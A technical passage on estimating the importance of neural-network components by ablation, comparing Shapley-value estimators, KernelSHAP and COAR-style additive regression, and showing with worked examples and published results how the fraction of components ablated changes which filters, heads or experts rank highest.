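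Bandit stopping is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, which is to find the best of many slot machines in as few pulls as possible. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score. It continues to sample only the filters whose interval contains the current $k$-th highest score, because the others are already clearly inside or outside the top $k$. It stops when no filters are left to sample. This suits a shortlist, which needs the right filters but not their exact scores. In SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, bandit stopping needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

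Ghorbani and Zou used $k = 100$ and mean ablation, and measured accuracy on 128 random images in each evaluation. Ablating the ten filters with the highest scores lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters changed nothing. Random filters are a weak baseline when most filters in a network matter little, so the tests on single classes are more informative. For these tests, they first excluded the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, because those filters would have dominated the list for every class. The classifier recognised only 8% of carousels after they ablated the top 20 remaining filters for "carousel", compared with 40% after they ablated the top 20 chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method. On the four classes they present, Shapley values also found critical filters more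 effectively than ablating filters one at a time.

They then used the negative end of the ranking to repair a model. A SqueezeNet trained to classify gender from photographs correctly classified 54.7% of the black women in a test set balanced by race and gender. Ablating the filters with the most negative scores for accuracy on that test set raised this to 81.9%, and overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%, without retraining.

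The Inception-v3 calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. It went through 3,000 orderings of the filters, usually stopping each within 1,500 filters, which comes to roughly 4.5 million evaluations, or 260 per filter. The paper prints a total ten times as high, which does not match the product of its own figures. COAR takes 2 to 22 evaluations per component, though each covers a single input.

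### Attention heads and experts

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied both shortcuts to XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 attention heads. They had trained it on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and wanted to find heads that harm its performance in other languages. Ablating the heads with clearly negative scores, four to nine per language, raised accuracy in all 15 languages tested, by an average of 1.59 percentage points. The fifth head in layer six scored positive for Swahili and negative for the other 14 languages.

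Held and Yang truncate each order once fewer than half of the heads remain, regardless of accuracy. They chose this rule to weight the scores towards a head's effect when most of the network is present, and to avoid setting a separate accuracy threshold for each dataset.

This rule changes what the scores measure. Ghorbani and Zou skip effects that are close to zero, so their result still approximates the Shapley value. Held and Yang skip effects of any size, so they estimate an average over models that retain at least about half of their heads. Held and Yang's scores no longer add up to the whole effect, because they omit changes in the output during the second half of each order, but they describe models closer to the one in use.

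Leaving out the most damaged models seems to have helped. Held and Yang ablated heads in order from the lowest score to the highest, using either their own scores or plain Shapley estimates. Accuracy with their scores was 1.6 percentage points higher on average over all numbers of heads, and 15.1 points higher when 44% of the heads were left. But their method also used bandit stopping, so some of the gain may come from less noisy estimates.

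Their stopping rule is less suitable for an audit. They stop sampling a head once the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero, since the head is then unlikely to be harmful. After $t$ samples with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the interval extends on either side of the mean by

$$\sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t},$$

where $R$ is the range of possible effects. Held and Yang set $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which makes the second term about $10.2/t$. A head that adds one percentage point of accuracy therefore needs more than 1,000 samples even if its effect never varies. Heads with large positive effects need the fewest samples, so their scores are the least precise. That does no harm in a search for harmful heads, but an auditor ranking the most important heads needs precision at the top. The calculation took several days on one GPU, with about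 100 times as many arithmetic operations as a gradient-based ranking.

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) used the same 50% rule to study grammar in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with 144 heads each. They scored the heads separately for each of 67 grammatical constructions and stopped sampling a head once it was clear whether its score was positive or negative. Grammatically related constructions tended to have similar scores across the heads, and ablating the top ten heads for a construction caused a large loss of accuracy.

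In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied their method, multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, to bigger components in a much larger language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The model has 32 layers with eight "experts" each. Experts are alternative subnetworks, and the model selects two per layer for each token. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 random orders of the 256 experts, or 256,000 evaluations, and measured performance on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. This took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, even with the weights compressed to four bits. The same number of orders for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B would take about a million evaluations, whereas Bair and colleagues rank those heads with 100 to 300.

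One expert in the first layer had a very high score on every task. Ablating it lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while ablating the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. This expert resembles the universal heads in Llama. Dixit and colleagues also tested the arithmetic scores on grade-school math problems, which the intact model solved about 65% of the time. Ablating the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as ablating a single high-scoring expert. After the 40 highest-scoring experts were ablated, the model solved none of the problems.

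### KernelSHAP

Sampling random orders makes poor use of each evaluation. An output measured partway through an order enters only two differences, for the components ablated just before and just after it, although the mask contains information about all $N$ components. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which uses evaluations more efficiently by estimating all the Shapley values together with a regression.

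The method relies on the fact that the Shapley values are themselves the solution to a regression problem. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write it as

$$\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_N}\;\sum_{0<|S|<N}\mu(S)\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S)=\frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)},$$

subject to $\beta_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i = v([N])$. Over all masks, the best coefficients $\beta_i$ are exactly the Shapley values $\phi_i$.

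The three-component example confirms this. All six masks with one or two intact components have the same weight, 1/3. Since A and B are duplicates, their coefficients are equal; call them $a$. The coefficients must add up to 9, so C's is $9-2a$. The sum of squared errors is then

$$2(a-6)^2 + (9-2a)^2 + (2a-6)^2 + 2a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 3.5$. This gives scores of 3.5, 3.5 and 2, the same as averaging over the six orders. The fit is not a close one: it predicts 5.5 for the model with A and C intact, where the true output is 9. Shapley values are the best additive description of the model under these weights and constraints, but the best additive description can still be poor.

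KernelSHAP samples masks with probabilities proportional to $\mu(S)$, rather than evaluating every mask, and fits the regression to that sample. So in practice, Shapley attribution is no more exhaustive than COAR. Both run a model under random masks, fit a linear regression and return one score per component. They differ in which masks they draw, and KernelSHAP also has the two constraints, which require evaluating the intact model and the fully ablated model once each. The constraints fix the common level of the scores, which COAR leaves undetermined.

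The choice of masks is the more important difference. The probability of drawing a mask that leaves $s$ of the $N$ components intact is proportional to $1/(s(N-s))$, which is greatest when almost all or almost none are intact. With 1,024 heads, about 35% of the evaluations run the model with less than a tenth of its heads ablated, another 35% with more than nine-tenths ablated, and 29% with a fraction in between.

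Covert and Lee also recommend evaluating every mask together with its complement, which swaps the intact and ablated components. Pairing makes the estimates converge considerably faster, but it also pairs every lightly ablated model with an almost completely ablated one. They compared KernelSHAP with a provably unbiased variant and found that the original has negligible bias and much lower variance, so they advise using the original. An analyst can use their method for estimating the remaining uncertainty to stop when the scores are precise enough, without guessing the number of evaluations beforehand.

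### Estimators with error bounds

KernelSHAP was widely used for years before anyone proved how many evaluations it needs. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) proved that a modified version needs on the order of $N\log N$ evaluations to bring the regression error close to the best possible. This version draws the number of intact components uniformly, then picks a random set of that size. In tests on input features, it roughly halved the error of the standard KernelSHAP software. When it is applied to model components, however, only about a tenth of the masks ablate less than a tenth of the model, so it evaluates even fewer models that resemble the deployed one than standard KernelSHAP does.

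*Adalina* (2026) gives explicit constants for the unbiased variant. If the output never exceeds $C$ in size, then

$$\frac{8C^2 N\log N}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

evaluations are enough to keep the combined error of all the scores (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,024 heads, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, a combined error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 21 million evaluations. As with random orders, the bound covers the worst possible $v$, and a real model may need far fewer.

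Most of these model evaluations are needed because components interact. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of paired sampling, notes that if the effects are purely additive, sampled KernelSHAP is exact once the masks provide $N-1$ independent equations. For 1,024 heads, that means 1,023 suitable masks plus the intact and fully ablated models, about as many evaluations as one-at-a-time ablation takes. Further evaluations are needed only to handle interactions and measurement noise.

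An additive fit can also reduce computation when components interact, by serving as a surrogate, a simpler function $h$ that approximates $v$ and whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that estimators based on averages and estimators based on regression have the same form of leading error, which depends on the surrogate and on how one samples the masks. One calculates the surrogate's Shapley values exactly and uses sampled masks only to estimate the correction for the remainder, $v - h$. The closer $h$ is to $v$, the less there is to estimate.

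The simplest surrogate is additive, and its Shapley values are its coefficients. An auditor who has already fitted additive scores could therefore start from them when estimating Shapley values and use further evaluations to estimate the remaining effects. Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, similarly fits a surrogate to a pilot sample, then uses the surrogate's errors to decide which masks to draw next. It had lower error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations.

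*PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for groups of components to the regression, then converts the result into one Shapley value per component. Its error guarantee requires a number of evaluations that grows slightly faster than the number of terms. Including every pair among 1,024 heads would mean 524,800 terms, so the analyst would have to choose in advance which interactions to include for a model of that size.

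## When do additive scores and Shapley values agree?

COAR's regression scores, one-at-a-time effects and Shapley values all average the change in output from switching on one component while some of the others are intact. They differ in how many others are intact. If components don't interact, that number doesn't matter, so all three methods give the same scores. Otherwise, the ablation fraction $\alpha$ determines how close the additive scores come to the Shapley values, and changing it can reverse a ranking.

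### The linear fit as a weighted Banzhaf value

Suppose that each component is intact with probability $p = 1-\alpha$, independently of the others, and that an analyst fits an additive model to the outputs of a very large number of such masks. Since the states of different components are uncorrelated, each score depends only on how its own component varies with the output:

$$w_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, v)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_i)} = \mathbb{E}[v \mid x_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid x_i = 0].$$

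The factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance and the variance cancels, so the score is the average output with the component intact minus the average output with it ablated. The subsampling estimator that Kramár and colleagues describe measures the same difference, so with unlimited runs it returns the same scores as the regression.

The other components have the same distribution in both averages, so one can match each mask that includes component $i$ with the mask that differs only in component $i$. This gives

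$$\beta_i(p) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{N-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which game theorists call the weighted Banzhaf value at $p$. The original Banzhaf value, a measure of a player's power in a game, sets $p = 1/2$ and so gives every set $S$ the same weight. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derived these values for any $p$ as the coefficients of the best linear fit, and credit Hammer and Holzman with the case $p = 1/2$.

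Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) reached the same result in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* while studying how a model's predictions depend on its training examples. Their version also covers the Lasso, whose penalty preserves the order of the scores it doesn't set to zero if the number of masks is unlimited.

### From one-at-a-time ablation to the Shapley value

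As $p$ approaches 1, all the weight in $\beta_i(p)$ moves to the single set that contains every other component, so the score approaches the effect that one-at-a-time ablation measures. As $p$ approaches 0, the score approaches the effect of switching on component $i$ alone in a fully ablated model.

The Shapley value is the average over everything in between:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \beta_i(p)\,dp .$$

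*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof. If we draw $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then keep each of the other $N-1$ components with probability $p$, the number kept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $N-1$, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. The resulting probabilities of the sets are exactly the weights in the Shapley formula.

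The identity goes back to Owen (1972). *Multilinear Extensions of Games* extended $v$ from masks of zeros and ones to the whole cube $[0,1]^N$. At a point $(p_1, \dots, p_N)$, the extended function is the expected output when each component $i$ is intact with probability $p_i$. The corners of the cube are the masks, and the main diagonal runs from the fully ablated model to the intact one. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the slope in direction $i$ at a point on the diagonal is $\beta_i(p)$, and that its average along the diagonal is the Shapley value. *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) showed that the slope at the midpoint is the Banzhaf value.

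An additive fit at one ablation fraction $\alpha$ measures the slope at one point of the diagonal. A component's Shapley value is the average of this slope along the diagonal, and the slope varies continuously, so the component's additive score equals its Shapley value at some $\alpha$. But that $\alpha$ can differ between components, and an auditor has to use the same $\alpha$ for all of them to rank them by score.

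### Fixed-size masks

Shah and colleagues ablate exactly $\alpha N$ components in each run, which makes the states slightly dependent. Masks of one size determine only the differences between scores, and these differences have a simple meaning:

$$w_i - w_j = \mathbb{E}\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\big],$$

where $T$ is a random set of $pN - 1$ other components. This is the average change in output from ablating $j$ instead of $i$. In the earlier four-component fit, for example, A scored 1 more than B. Ablating B instead of A raised the output by 0.5 when C was the other intact component and by 1.5 when D was, an average of 1.

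For independent masks, the equation is the same except that the size of $T$ varies from run to run. This makes little difference in a large model. For example, if 20 of 1,024 heads are ablated, then in runs that ablate exactly one of two given heads, any third head is intact with probability 98.14% under fixed-size masks and 98.05% under independent masks.

More general results of this kind hold for functions of low degree, here meaning outputs whose interactions involve only a few components at a time. *Invariance principle on the slice* (2015) shows that such functions, when written in a standard form called harmonic, have similar means and variances under the two kinds of sampling. *Harmonicity and invariance on slices of the Boolean cube* (2015) proves that their whole distributions are similar.

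The approximation fails in very small models. If a model has five components and each run ablates exactly one, the other four stay intact, so the score differences match those from one-at-a-time ablation even though $\alpha$ is 20%.

Li and Yu (2024) show in *One Sample Fits All* that if a score averages a component's marginal effects using weights that depend only on the number of intact components, then some weighting of the masks makes the best linear fit give exactly the same score differences. For the Shapley value, those mask weights are KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP's two constraints therefore don't affect the ranking, provided that the regression covers all masks. In the earlier example with duplicates A and B, A would still score 1.5 more than C without the constraints.

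### How each method divides an interaction

The proof that the Shapley value is unique used an expansion of $v$ in which each group of components $R$ adds its weight $c_R$ when all its members are intact:

$$v(S) = \sum_{R\subseteq S} c_R .$$

A term's order is its number of members, $t$. Terms of order 1 are the components' separate effects, and those of order 2 or more are interactions. A positive interaction means that components need each other, and a negative one usually means that they are redundant. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, found both kinds when they masked parts of a photograph that a model had described as a dog playing with a basketball. The interaction between the dog and the ball was positive, while different parts of the dog interacted negatively.

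The Shapley value divides each weight equally, so a member's share is $1/t$. In the additive fit, the share depends on $p$. Switching on a member adds $c_R$ only if the other $t-1$ members are already intact, which has a probability of $p^{t-1}$ under independent masks. Therefore

$$\beta_i(p) = \sum_{R\ni i} p^{\,|R|-1}\,c_R .$$

Marichal and Mathonet derive this formula. Averaging $p^{t-1}$ over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley share of $1/t$. The table shows each member's share of the weight.

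| Order of the term | Fit at α = 5% | Fit at α = 50% | Fit at α = 75% | Shapley value | α at which the shares match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 0.1 | 23% |

If components do not interact, additive scores equal Shapley values at every ablation fraction. If all interactions are between pairs, the two are equal at $\alpha = 50\%$. With interactions of several orders, no single fraction makes them equal in general.

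Additive scores and Shapley values disagree at 50%, for example, when a task needs any two of three components, a case Marichal and Mathonet discuss as a majority vote. Each pair has a weight of 1 and the triple has a weight of −2, so each component's additive score is $2p - 2p^2$. This is 0.5 at $\alpha = 50\%$, while the Shapley value is 1/3. A fourth component that adds 0.4 regardless of the others would rank below the other three by additive score and above them by Shapley value.

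Averaging the scores from two additive fits, at $\alpha = 21.1\%$ and $\alpha = 78.9\%$, can approximate the Shapley values better than one fit. The average gives every member exactly $1/t$ of any interaction up to order four, because the standard two-point rule for integrating cubic polynomials uses these values. At order five, the average share is 0.194 instead of 0.2. Kang and colleagues found that interactions between parts of an input usually involve fewer than five parts. If the same were true of model components, two additive fits would come close to the Shapley values, though the second would require ablating almost four-fifths of the model's components.

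Drawing a new $p$ for each run and fitting one ordinary regression to all the runs does not produce Shapley values. Runs with $p$ near one half have more influence on the regression, and each member's share of an interaction among $t$ components becomes $6/((t+1)(t+2))$. This matches the Shapley share, $1/t$, for pairs but is too small for larger interactions, at 0.3 for triples and 1/7 for groups of five. Lin and colleagues correct the imbalance by replacing the 1 for an intact component with a multiple of $1/p$, and the 0 for an ablated one with the same multiple of $-1/(1-p)$. Because these values grow without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, in practice Lin and colleagues mostly draw $p$ from a grid of intermediate values.

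Besides agreement on pairs, robustness to noise is another argument for ablating half of the components. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that, among a broad class of scores that includes the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value gives the ranking that tolerates the most noise in the measured outputs. If each run ablates a fraction $\alpha$ of the components, the variance of a fitted score is about $\sigma^2/(m\,\alpha(1-\alpha))$, where $m$ is the number of runs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each run. For the same precision, an auditor would need about five times as many runs at $\alpha = 5\%$ as at 50%, and about 13 times as many at 2%. One objection is that few models still work with half of their components missing, since losing a tenth was enough to break Inception-v3.

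### A ranking that reverses

Take a model with five components. Either A or B is enough for one part of a task, which is worth 1. C and D are both needed for another part, also worth 1. E adds 0.3 by itself. The output is

$$v = (x_A + x_B - x_A x_B) + x_C x_D + 0.3\,x_E .$$

A and B each matter only when the other is ablated, so each has an additive score of $\alpha$. C and D each matter only when the other is intact, so each scores $1-\alpha$. E scores 0.3 for any $\alpha$.

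| Method | A and B, each | C and D, each | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Additive fit, α = 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Additive fit, α = 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Additive fit, α = 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Below $\alpha = 30\%$, C and D rank first, then E, then A and B. A and B move ahead of E above 30% and ahead of C and D above 50%. Above 70%, E also ranks higher than C and D. At $\alpha = 5\%$, an auditor with time to inspect three components would choose C, D and E and miss A and B, whose joint ablation lowers the output by 1 out of 2.3.

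The scores at $\alpha = 5\%$ correctly measure the effect of ablating each component in a nearly intact model. Ablating A there does almost nothing, so A should rank last for someone who wants to know which components the model cannot spare. But a score of 0.05 is misleading for an auditor looking for every component that takes part in a behaviour. Adding the scores also gives the wrong effect for pairs. The sum predicts that ablating A and B together lowers the output by 0.1, a tenth of the true effect, and that ablating C and D together lowers it by 1.9 instead of 1.

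Checking the total does not expose these errors. The five scores add up to 2.3 at every ablation fraction, which equals the difference between the intact and fully ablated models, but only because the errors on the two pairs happen to cancel. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that the Shapley value is the only score of this kind that always adds up to the full effect.

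Stopping the Shapley calculation early moves its scores towards those at small $\alpha$. In a large model, Held and Yang's rule of stopping at half the heads amounts to averaging over values of $p$ from about 0.5 to 1. If these five components were part of such a model, A and B would score about 0.25 each and C and D about 0.75 each. A and B would again rank below E, so the rule undervalues redundant components.

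Larger redundant groups are harder to detect. If any one of $r$ interchangeable components is enough, each scores $\alpha^{r-1}$, because it matters only when all the others are ablated. Three such components score 0.0025 each at $\alpha = 5\%$, compared with a Shapley value of 1/3. Ten of them score 0.075 each at $\alpha = 75\%$, not far below their Shapley value of 0.1.

*Datamodels* (2022) describes the same trade-off for training examples. If many training images show planes against blue skies, removing a few of them at random barely changes how a model classifies another such plane, so each image gets almost no weight even though their total effect may be large. Removing most of the training set lets the regression spread that effect over the whole group. But if a prediction depends on just a few unusual images, removing that much makes the regression spread weight over many other missing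 images too. Removing more of the training set therefore works better when a prediction depends on a large group of images than when it depends on a few.

A ranking is therefore hard to interpret without its ablation fraction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues more generally that attributions are meaningful only relative to choices like this one, and recommends that studies report those choices.

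### How a good fit can hide A and B

Analysts usually judge an additive model by how much of the variation in output it explains. Under independent masks, this share follows directly from the scores, by a formula that Marichal and Mathonet derive:

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\sum_i \beta_i(p)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(v)} .$$

The unexplained part comes entirely from interactions, as Saunshi and colleagues also prove.

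Consider the term "A or B" on its own. It is 0 when both components are ablated, with probability $\alpha^2$, and 1 otherwise, so its variance is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha^2)$. Both scores equal $\alpha$, which makes the explained variance $2\alpha^3(1-\alpha)$. The ratio is

$$R^2_{A\text{ or }B} = \frac{2\alpha^3(1-\alpha)}{\alpha^2(1-\alpha)(1+\alpha)} = \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

Replacing $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ gives the share for "C and D".

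| α | "A or B" explained | "C and D" explained | Whole output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 97% | 95% |
| 25% | 40% | 86% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| 75% | 86% | 40% | 78% |

At $\alpha = 5\%$, the fit explains 95% of the variance of the whole output but only a tenth of the variance of "A or B". The poor fit to that term hardly affects the total because a mask ablates both A and B in only one run out of 400, so the term contributes less than 3% of the output's variance. Setting the scores of A and B to zero would lower the share of the output's variance explained from 95.2% to 95.0%. Shah and colleagues use the correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which would be 0.98 with the correct scores and 0.97 with A and B left out.

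The overall fit is worst at 50%, which is the only fraction at which the scores equal the Shapley values. Someone who chose $\alpha$ by maximising the fit would move away from the Shapley ranking.

These figures assume unlimited runs. With few runs, the data may contain no information about a redundant pair. Bair and colleagues used 100 runs at $\alpha = 2\%$ for mathematics, which gives about a 4% chance that at least one run ablates both members of a given pair. COAR used 50,000 runs on ResNet-18, with a tenth of the filters ablated in each, which would ablate a given pair together about 500 times. That is enough to detect an effect, but each member of a pair like A and B would still score only 0.1.

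Saunshi and colleagues showed how to estimate the unexplained part without fitting any scores. Their method draws a random mask, redraws some of the components' states to make a second mask, and multiplies the two outputs. Repeating this with more or fewer redrawn states shows how much of the output's variation comes from interactions, because high-order terms lose their correlation fastest. The number of evaluations depends on the desired accuracy, not the number of components, which is useful for a model with tens of thousands of them. However, the method estimates the same overall share as before, so in the five-component example the estimate would also be reassuringly low at $\alpha = 5\%$.

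### The scale of the output

Some interactions come from the choice of output. Saunshi and colleagues analyse a function that equals 1 when more than half of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. A model's probability for the correct answer might behave this way if it switches sharply between near-certainty and failure. Suppose the group has 21 components, so any 11 suffice. A component then affects the output only if exactly ten of the other 20 are intact. At $\alpha = 5\%$, this happens so rarely that the component's additive score is about 0.00000001, even though ablating all 21 lowers the output by almost 1. Each component's Shapley value is 1/21, or about 0.05.

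With a smoother version of this function, changing the scale can remove the problem. If a probability $P$ is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the sum of the components' contributions, its log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$, equals that sum. The log-odds then contains no interactions, so additive scores, one-at-a-time effects and Shapley values all agree at any $\alpha$. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason additive models of training data work well on the correct-class margin, which keeps rising after the probability levels off near 1.

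Auditors have reason to measure a margin or a logit difference where possible, because accuracy and probability both level off. This choice removes only the interactions that the scale creates. If B performs A's function when A is missing, ablating A alone also leaves the logit difference unchanged, and the methods disagree on either scale.

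## How well do additive scores predict ablations, and at what ablation fraction?

Theory explains why the ablation fraction matters when components interact, but not how strong the interactions are in a trained network. To estimate this, researchers can fit additive scores to some random ablations and use them to predict the results of others. Shah and colleagues did this in 2024 for several image classifiers and two small language models. The scores predicted new ablations fairly well, considering how many nonlinear steps separate a component from the output, but they left much of the variation unexplained. Researchers also disagree about what fraction of components to ablate in each run, with choices ranging from 1% to 75%.

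### COAR's accuracy on new masks

For each test image, Shah and colleagues ran the model under new random masks and compared the correct-class margins with those predicted by the image's additive scores. They calculated the correlation across masks for each image, then averaged it over images. With 5% of the filters ablated in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average correlation was 0.65. They also tested one-at-a-time scores and three gradient-based methods, and the best of these four alternatives, one-at-a-time scores, reached 0.34.

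| Model and task | α used for fitting | Correlation at each test fraction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 5% | 0.65 at 5% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 5% | 0.7 at 5%, 0.6 at 10% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

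Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. By this measure, COAR explained roughly 42% of the variance on ImageNet, while one-at-a-time scores explained about 12%. For GPT-2 with 2.5% of components ablated, COAR explained about 72%.

The unexplained part is not random noise in the outputs, because the same image and mask always give the same margin. It comes from interactions, and from errors in the scores due to the limited number of runs. Varying the number of runs separates these causes. If $R$ is the highest correlation that any additive scores could reach, an ordinary regression with $m$ runs and $N$ components reaches about

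$$\rho \approx \frac{R}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{N}{m-N}\cdot\dfrac{1-R^2}{R^2}}}.$$

On ResNet-18, cutting the number of runs from 50,000 to 10,000 lowered the correlation from about 0.7 to 0.65. A correlation of 0.7 with 50,000 runs implies a ceiling $R$ of about 0.72, from which the formula predicts 0.63 with 10,000 runs, close to the measured 0.65. Unlimited runs would therefore have raised the correlation by only about 0.02. About half of the total variation was unexplained, and nearly all of that came from interactions.

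Butler and colleagues found a similar ceiling when they masked parts of a model's input. With more masks, the fit of an additive Lasso levelled off, while a method that includes interactions kept improving.

One-at-a-time scores do badly in this test partly because they measure effects in a nearly intact model, whereas each test mask removes 5% of the filters at once. *HydraHead* (2026), which ranks the attention heads of a small language model, notes that single ablations underestimate the importance of heads that have backups and that the ranks of individual heads are noisy. Because the effects are so small, a lower-precision 16-bit format could also give identical scores to heads whose effects differed.

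### Why predictions are best near the fitted fraction

Scores fitted at one ablation fraction can predict ablations at another, but usually less well than scores fitted at that other fraction. Shah and colleagues fitted two sets of scores for ResNet-50, one at $\alpha = 5\%$ and one at $\alpha = 10\%$. The 5% scores predicted light ablations better, and the 10% scores predicted heavier ones better.

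A formula explains this pattern. Suppose that the test masks ablate each component independently. Let $w$ be any list of scores, $\beta'$ the best additive scores at the test fraction, and $R'$ the correlation that $\beta'$ achieves. Then the correlation between the predictions from $w$ and the actual outputs is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i w_i\beta'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \beta_i'^2}}\;R'.$$

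The fraction in front of $R'$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Since this similarity can't exceed 1, no scores predict ablations better at the test fraction than those fitted there with unlimited runs. If all masks have the same size, the formula holds after subtracting each list's mean from its scores.

On ImageNet, COAR's result shows that $R'$ is at least 0.65 at $\alpha = 5\%$. One-at-a-time scores reached 0.34. If we treat the averages over images as results for a single image, the similarity between the one-at-a-time scores and the best scores was at most about 0.52, so the two rankings must have differed considerably.

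The earlier five-component model, in which A and B are redundant and C and D need each other, gives these correlations with unlimited runs:

| Scores fitted at | Tested at α = 5% | Tested at α = 50% | Tested at α = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 5% | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| α = 50% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| α = 75% | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

In each column, the scores fitted at that fraction have the highest correlation. Within a row, the highest correlation may be at a different fraction, because $R'$ also changes. For example, GPT-2 scores fitted at 2.5% had a correlation of 0.85 at that fraction but 0.89 at 1%. This is probably because lighter ablation causes fewer interactions, which raises $R'$ enough to outweigh the effect of the mismatch between the scores. The fall from 0.74 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 likewise reflects a growing mismatch and possibly a change in $R'$, and only refitting at 15%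 could separate the two.

### What one correlation can miss

In the five-component model, the scores fitted at 5% ablation and those fitted at 75% both predict well at their own fractions, but one set ranks C and D above A and B and the other ranks them below. A high correlation at one fraction is therefore no evidence that the ranking would be similar at another.

Leaving out A and B hardly changed the correlation at 5%, and leaving out a top-ranked component can also make little difference. If one of ResNet-18's 2,306 filters accounts for 1% of the sum of the squared scores, 23 times its equal share, setting its score to zero would only lower the correlation from 0.740 to 0.736.

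Finally, the new masks choose filters at random, not by score. If each run ablates a tenth of the filters, only about one run in ten billion ablates all ten filters on a given shortlist. The correlation therefore gives almost no evidence about what happens when an auditor ablates the ten highest-scoring filters together.

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which filters to ablate. For the classifier that mistook images with a blue square for airplanes, they compared the filters' scores on ten pairs of images, with and without the square. Ablating 25 filters selected this way raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point. In ResNet-50, ablating eight of the 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. These edits are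 better evidence for a shortlist than the correlation is, because they test the filters the scores selected. They don't show whether the scores missed other filters with the same function.

### The case for light ablation

Shah and colleagues chose the ablation fraction $\alpha$ by checking how much random ablations damaged the model, because they argue that a model that no longer works is not representative of the original. They measured test accuracy and the correlation across images between the outputs of the ablated and intact models. Both fell as $\alpha$ increased. Ablating 15% of the components greatly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets but not of the vision transformer. They settled on 10% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, 5% for the ImageNet models and 2.5% for the language models.

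Bair and colleagues give a similar reason for ablating few heads: heavy ablation damages performance so much that it obscures each head's contribution. They tried fractions from 1% to 10%, with up to 400 masks, and kept the setting whose top-ranked heads did the most damage when ablated. Across 24 combinations of model and task, the best fraction was 1% in seven cases, 2% in ten, 5% in seven and 10% in none.

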